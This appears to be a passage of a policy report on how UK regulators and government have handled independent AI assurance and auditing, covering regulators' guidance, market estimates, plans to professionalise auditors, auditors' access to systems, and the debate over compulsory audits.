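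In its guidance on the mandatory risk assessments under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom recommends, but does not require, that services consider the results of outside assessments, which it calls "enhanced inputs". These might cover systems that moderate content or estimate users' ages. Ofcom thought that outsiders could add independence and detail, and could help services that lack the staff to do the work. It also suggested that assurance might help operators of essential digital infrastructure understand and reproduce their automated decisions, an ability that the government's cyber security framework includes among its signs of good practice.

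The FCA was much less specific. It said that financial firms "may wish to use assurance techniques" to help them comply and manage risk, but that they remain responsible. This fits its general approach of holding firms to account for how they treat customers, whatever technology they use. The FCA did not say in the article whether an outside audit of a bank's lending model would satisfy it.

The CMA mostly explained the law. It said that firms may reduce the risks to competition and consumers by following its principles for the market in foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products. It also told anyone who designs or carries out AI assurance to take account of consumer law, which applies to a business using an AI tool even if another company built it. It did not explain how a firm could use an independent audit to show that it complies.

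The DRCF had already warned that a good audit could not always be treated as proof of compliance, and none of the four regulators committed to treating it that way. The "firmer view" promised in September 2022 became four separate views, and only the ICO's and Ofcom's give external auditors much they can use.

### Advice hubs and live testing

The DRCF first tried a more modest service than the shared sandbox described in H6. Its AI and Digital Hub, a pilot that opened in April 2024, let innovators ask questions that crossed the regulators' remits and receive a joint informal answer, rather than approach each regulator in turn. The hub gave companies advice about the law based on their descriptions of their products, but it did not produce evidence of how those products behaved.

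The Thematic Innovation Hub followed in October 2025, with AI agents as its first subject. The DRCF (2026) described it as a way to maintain dialogue between industry and regulators. The hub asked for written views and held a webinar, policy sessions and two roundtables, in London and Edinburgh. Firms said that agents act and change far faster than people can review them, and suggested releasing new abilities in steps and monitoring them in real time. The hub concluded, among other things, that "cross-regulatory sandboxes" could help build trust, so the shared testing imagined in 2022 was still only a proposal in April 2026.

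In 2025 the FCA set up AI Live Testing, in which financial firms try out AI in real market conditions with the regulator's support. This goes beyond what either hub offered, but it covers only the FCA's field. A bank could use it to explore how a system treats customers under FCA rules, but might still need to ask the ICO about the personal data involved.

### AI agents

In 2026 the regulators turned their joint work to AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks for a user instead of only answering questions. The DRCF published their first substantial paper on the subject, *The Future of Agentic AI*, on 31 March. As the law firm Ashurst explains, it sets out five levels of autonomy, rising from "tool" through "assistant" and "operator" to the largely theoretical "collaborator" and "autonomous actor". Firms at the Thematic Innovation Hub wanted regulators to use a scale like this and to base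 duties on how much an agent can do alone and where a firm uses it.

It is even harder to learn how an agent will behave by testing it in isolation. An agent that books travel might deal with several companies' systems and keep working long after the user's first instruction. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) notes that respondents to the DRCF's call for input recommended rigorous testing, threat analysis and simulated attacks, alongside ordinary cyber security controls. Respondents' recommendations are not regulatory requirements.

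On 30 October the regulators issued a joint statement on personal AI agents, which consumers use to shop or manage their affairs. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) describes the work under way and how existing law applies to these agents. The regulators did not announce a new duty to test or audit the agents.

The letter the regulators sent to four ministers on 16 November was more pointed. According to the DRCF (2026), it was meant to update ministers and set out what the regulators expect of firms that bring personal agents to market. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) reports that they want such firms to talk to them "early and openly", and complained that some had not done so with all the relevant regulators. Early conversations could let regulators ask for test results before a launch, but would not require a firm to commission an independent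 assessment.

The FCA published its own expectations the following week in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which is addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that technology companies could come under financial regulation if their agents arrange loans, help make payments or take investment decisions for consumers. Such a company could then face the powers the FCA already had in 2022, including its power to demand information about data and code.

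## What UK government policy on AI assurance did with the same questions

The government was already trying to build a market in independent checks on AI when the DRCF called such a market a possible "third way". Its plan, the CDEI's *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), came out nearly five months before the DRCF's audit paper, and the DRCF cited it. The CDEI wanted the UK to have a thriving assurance industry within five years. It named six things that needed work: demand for assurance, the supply of services, standards, the trustworthiness of assurance providers, regulation and independent research.

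Some of the DRCF's hypotheses resemble proposals in this plan. The CDEI asked regulators to turn their concerns about AI into guidelines that an assurer could check, which is close to H3. It described accreditation as "checking the checkers", the idea behind H5, but thought it was too early to say whether accreditation or a chartered profession would suit AI better. It also wanted companies to open their systems to outside researchers, as many do in cyber security, where they have procedures for receiving reports of flaws and sometimes pay for them. Ideas in later policy that resemble the DRCF's paper may therefore have come from the CDEI.

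In March 2023 the UK government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which left existing regulators to apply five broad principles in their own fields. A case study in the paper mentioned the DRCF's discussion papers on the harms and auditing of algorithms, but only as an example of regulators working together. The white paper also noted that the DRCF had not been created to deliver all the central functions the government wanted, such as monitoring AI risks across the economy. The government would perform these itself at first. It also promised a sandbox shared between regulators, much like H6, but credited the recommendation to Sir Patrick Vallance, then its chief scientific adviser.

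The white paper gave assurance a supporting role. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance*, published in 2024, explains that the principles set out what AI systems should achieve, while assurance and technical standards help organisations work out how. DSIT, which had taken over the CDEI's work, then published guidance in March 2024 for companies that buy AI for recruitment.

The DRCF's influence is easier to see in DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (November 2024), a study of the AI assurance market. DSIT cited "a recent DRCF study" four times, on what large and small providers offer, the influence of foreign laws, the need for standards and the lack of agreed definitions. These points match what providers told the regulators in interviews published that July, so DSIT was almost certainly citing those interviews rather than the 2022 paper.

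### How big the market is

DSIT estimated that 524 firms were supplying AI assurance in the UK, employing about 12,572 people and generating £1.01 billion in gross value added (the value of their output minus the cost of the goods and services used to produce it). Relative to the size of its economy, the UK's market was larger than those of the United States, Germany and France.

Only 84 of these firms specialise in AI assurance, and they account for £0.36 billion of the total. Another 225 develop AI, 182 are diversified businesses and 33 adopted AI and provide assurance in-house. The £1.01 billion therefore covers a much broader industry than the external audit market the DRCF had discussed.

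Ten months later, the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) set out a plan for the independent part of the industry. DSIT had promised it by the end of 2024. The minister's foreword repeats the figure of 524 firms, but the introduction gives 161 and cites the same 2024 analysis, without explaining the difference.

The forecasts differ even more. In 2024 DSIT thought the industry could reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing as it had over the previous five years, even with many of the existing barriers in place. In 2025 the government put the 2035 figure at £18.8 billion if barriers to AI adoption were removed. Starting from £1.01 billion in 2024, the industry would have to grow by about 18% a year for 11 years to reach the first figure. It would have to grow by about 30% a year to reach the second, which is better read as an ambition.

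DSIT's research also gave reasons to doubt that demand would grow that fast without help. In a survey of 1,347 business leaders, only 44% felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with UK regulations. Most users of assurance bought it to protect their reputations. In focus groups, members of the public said they wouldn't trust assurance that came only from a profit-seeking developer, and looked for simple signs of quality such as a familiar brand or a kitemark.

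### Why the government started with people

The government identified four barriers in the 2025 roadmap. Buyers couldn't tell whether the assurance on sale was any good, providers couldn't find enough people with the right skills, auditors struggled to get information about the systems they were auditing, and too little research was going into new methods. The DRCF had heard the complaints about judging quality and getting information in 2022, and it heard both again in its 2024 interviews, along with the complaint about skills.

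The government considered three ways to improve quality. It could support a profession, with individual practitioners earning a certificate or joining a register. It could have the methods certified, so that a provider might earn a quality mark for the way it tests for bias. Or it could encourage the accreditation of whole firms, with UKAS, the national accreditation body, confirming that a firm is competent and impartial. The roadmap did not cover certifying AI products themselves, so none of the three would produce the kitemark that people in the focus groups were looking for.

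The government chose to professionalise AI assurance, mainly because the other two routes depend on technical standards that were still being written or that few firms had adopted. It worried that certifying a method of testing bias would suggest a consensus among experts that did not exist. Certification might also discourage providers from updating a certified method. Providers often combine several methods to suit one client, which would make it hard to decide what a certificate should cover. The government was also concerned about cost. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms had opted out because of the expense.

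Accrediting firms would be similarly difficult because UKAS would need requirements that applied to every firm, but one might review a client's policies while another tested a client's models. The government thought it more feasible in the near term to certify a firm's management system, meaning the procedures it uses to deliver a consistent service.

This position is more cautious than H5, under which regulators might have accredited auditors who could then certify systems. Respondents to the DRCF had warned that accreditation could be costly for regulators and burdensome for auditing firms. The government shared the worry about small firms, at least for certifying methods, but its main objection was that the market was not mature enough. It left open a return to both routes.

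Immature standards are a problem for a profession too. An examiner can test whether a candidate understands statistics and data protection law, but a qualified auditor still has to decide which measure of fairness to apply and what result would count as a failure. A qualification also does not change who pays the auditor. The agreement between ORCAA and HireVue limited what ORCAA's audit of HireVue examined, and better-qualified staff would have faced the same limits. A profession could help if its code required members to refuse misleading commissions or disclose the limits of their work, and if someone enforced that code.

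The government thought it might be premature to create a regulated profession at once. It planned to start with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills practitioners need. The first professional certificate might be in auditing, because auditing was more mature than the rest of the market. Research the government commissioned with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, had found that auditors need to judge a system's effects on society as well as its technical compliance. Auditors had no clear route into the work, and firms mostly trained their own.

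The government's model was the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets standards of competence for cyber security specialists. The government had also received plenty of advice from BCS, which had an interest in the outcome and had called for AI assurance professionals to be registered. BCS says its recommendations appear throughout the roadmap.

Accreditation work continued while the government worked on the profession. In September 2025 UKAS reported that seven certification bodies, including BSI, the British standards body, were close to completing its assessment, and that 12 more were applying. They wanted accreditation to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. UKAS was observing their assessors at work in the UK, the United States, China and India. Accreditation makes a certificate more credible as evidence of how a company manages AI, but the certificate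 doesn't cover how any one model behaves.

### What auditors and researchers can see

In the roadmap, the government blamed auditors' limited access partly on trade secrets and poor records. It added that some firms prioritise releasing products, or do not realise how risky their systems are. A firm that does not know what the auditor needs may also share too much and expose personal data or weaken its own security.

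Much of this resembles what providers told the DRCF in 2024, although the government did not name the DRCF in the main text of the roadmap. The roadmap's references include *Code and conduct*, a paper on third-party auditing from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which had helped the DRCF with its 2022 workshop. The government therefore had more than one source for the argument.

The government considered three ways to give auditors the access they need. Auditors could examine a system inside a secure computing environment, where they could run tests without taking away the data or the model. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the most advanced models, had piloted this with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. Alternatively, standards could specify what a developer has to disclose, or the government could back guidelines on what clients should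 share. The government chose to work towards guidelines, first mapping what different kinds of auditor need. Guidelines would help an auditor and a willing client who are unsure what to share, but they would not let the auditor insist on access if the client refuses.

None of this helps researchers who work without a company's invitation, some of whom had told the DRCF that they risked legal action. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 deals with part of the problem by letting ministers make regulations that require online services to give information to independent researchers studying online safety. The Act gives researchers no right to data until ministers make those regulations. Even then, the regulations would help only with research on services covered by the Online Safety Act, such as social media platforms and search engines, and not with testing an employer's CV-screening tool, for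 example.

### The consortium and the fund

The government announced the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026, nine months after promising it. BCS leads the group, whose other founding members include UKAS, BSI, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the National Physical Laboratory, which is responsible for the UK's measurement standards. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, runs an advisory group of companies.

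The consortium has an initial term of one year. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists what it should produce in that time:

- a framework of the skills and competencies that practitioners need;
- a voluntary code of ethics and a process for registering those who follow it;
- requirements for the information auditors should receive;
- recommendations on data standards and on fitting UK qualifications to foreign systems;
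- recommendations on how the profession should develop, including whether to use certification or registration.

The code and the register are the measures most relevant to the "wild west" that people in the industry complained of in 2022. The consortium's remit for the code includes independence and accountability, so the code could address auditors' dependence on their clients for income. But auditors can decline to sign the code and carry on working, and the register would constrain them only if buyers refused to hire anyone who was not on it.

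About a third of the way through the year, there was little finished work to judge. techUK's *One year on* (2026), written for an event on 28 September, describes the code, the skills framework and the work on information as still under way.

In July 2026 a new Prime Minister broke up DSIT, the department that had set up the consortium, and moved AI strategy and the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet on the reorganisation, does not mention AI assurance. Penketh wrote that month in *All change in government departments for the tech sector* that BCS was waiting for official confirmation of where the consortium would sit.

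The funding is harder to trace. In the roadmap, the government announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways to assess highly capable AI, with first-round applications due to open in spring 2026. It then gave NPL a contract to set up a Centre for AI Measurement, which is meant to speed up the creation of tests for AI systems, research good practice in evaluation, help companies validate new assurance products and share knowledge across the industry. NPL calls the Centre a "cornerstone" of the fund, and ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* describes it as part of the £11 million.

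According to the procurement notices on Find a Tender (2026), the contract is worth £10.5 million, or £12.6 million with VAT. The government awarded it without an open competition, and it runs for an estimated four years from April 2026. If it all comes out of the fund, almost nothing is left for anyone else. Yet in September techUK was still writing about what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications". The government may have found more money or paid for part of the Centre from another budget.

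A national measurement laboratory is a sensible place to work on the missing standards, and four years is a realistic period for such research. But the tests that certified methods would depend on may not be ready until well after the consortium's first year.

### Voluntary or compulsory

The government has left firms free to decide whether to buy assurance. It argued in 2024 that its measures should add value without becoming a burden or holding back the market. The case for waiting is reasonable while the standards are unsettled, because a legal duty to buy audits would send many firms to providers whose quality nobody can yet check, and some firms might buy the cheapest audit that satisfied the law.

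Industry adds that buyers want assurance anyway. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) reports that investors ask for evidence of assurance before funding a company, insurers consider it when deciding what to cover, and purchasers are starting to write AI governance requirements into contracts. techUK gives no figures, but these groups have leverage. An employer buying recruitment software, for example, can demand an audit before it signs.

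But investors and insurers will each ask about their own risks. An investor wants to know whether a company might be sued or lose customers, and an insurer whether it will have to pay out. If a hiring tool unfairly rejects people who never learn why, neither may lose anything. DSIT's finding that firms seek assurance mostly to protect their reputations is consistent with this. This is why the Institute for the Future of Work had asked the DRCF for compulsory external audits of any system that might affect people's work.

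Since July 2023, a New York City law has barred employers from using certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor compares selection rates for groups defined by sex, race and ethnicity, using the same kind of ratio as the four-fifths rule. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

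For *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and Data & Society checked 391 employers for these summaries and found published audits from only 18. This does not show how many employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that replace human discretion or substantially assist it. Some employers may not use such tools, and others can conclude that their software is not covered, which outsiders have little means of checking.

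The New York evidence counts against a duty that employers can interpret for themselves, but much less against compulsory audits in general. A UK law could list the uses it covers, make firms register the systems they use, and give a regulator the job of checking. New York's law also created some demand, even for providers in the UK.

The Ada Lovelace Institute has supported building a profession. It examined the idea in its 2025 report *Going Pro?*. Its senior researcher Lara Groves said at the consortium's launch that a professional sector would help firms show that their systems are trustworthy and serve the public interest. A profession is compatible with either policy. If Parliament later made audits compulsory, it would need qualified people to carry them out, so the consortium's work could make such a law more practical.

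Voluntary testing of the most advanced models has already run into problems. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out that the AI Security Institute cannot legally compel a company to submit a model for testing. In September 2026 the White House asked leading developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them, and the institute lost its early access for 17 days.

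Ministers responded with more government testing. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026), the AI minister, told Parliament in October that the country could not rely solely on developers to assess the risks of their own systems. He confirmed that the institute was testing new models again and promised work on how outsiders could verify developers' claims. He did not announce a duty on firms to commission audits, although he had written to a parliamentary committee in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

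Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the government use its buying power. The AI Security Institute would help set the requirements for firms that assess AI in critical national infrastructure, and UKAS would certify the firms that met them. This would create steady demand without a general duty to buy audits, and private clients could use the same list of certified firms. It would also bring back the assessment of whole firms, which the government put off in 2025, but for a narrower set of uses, where it should be easier to agree on what a competent auditor must do.
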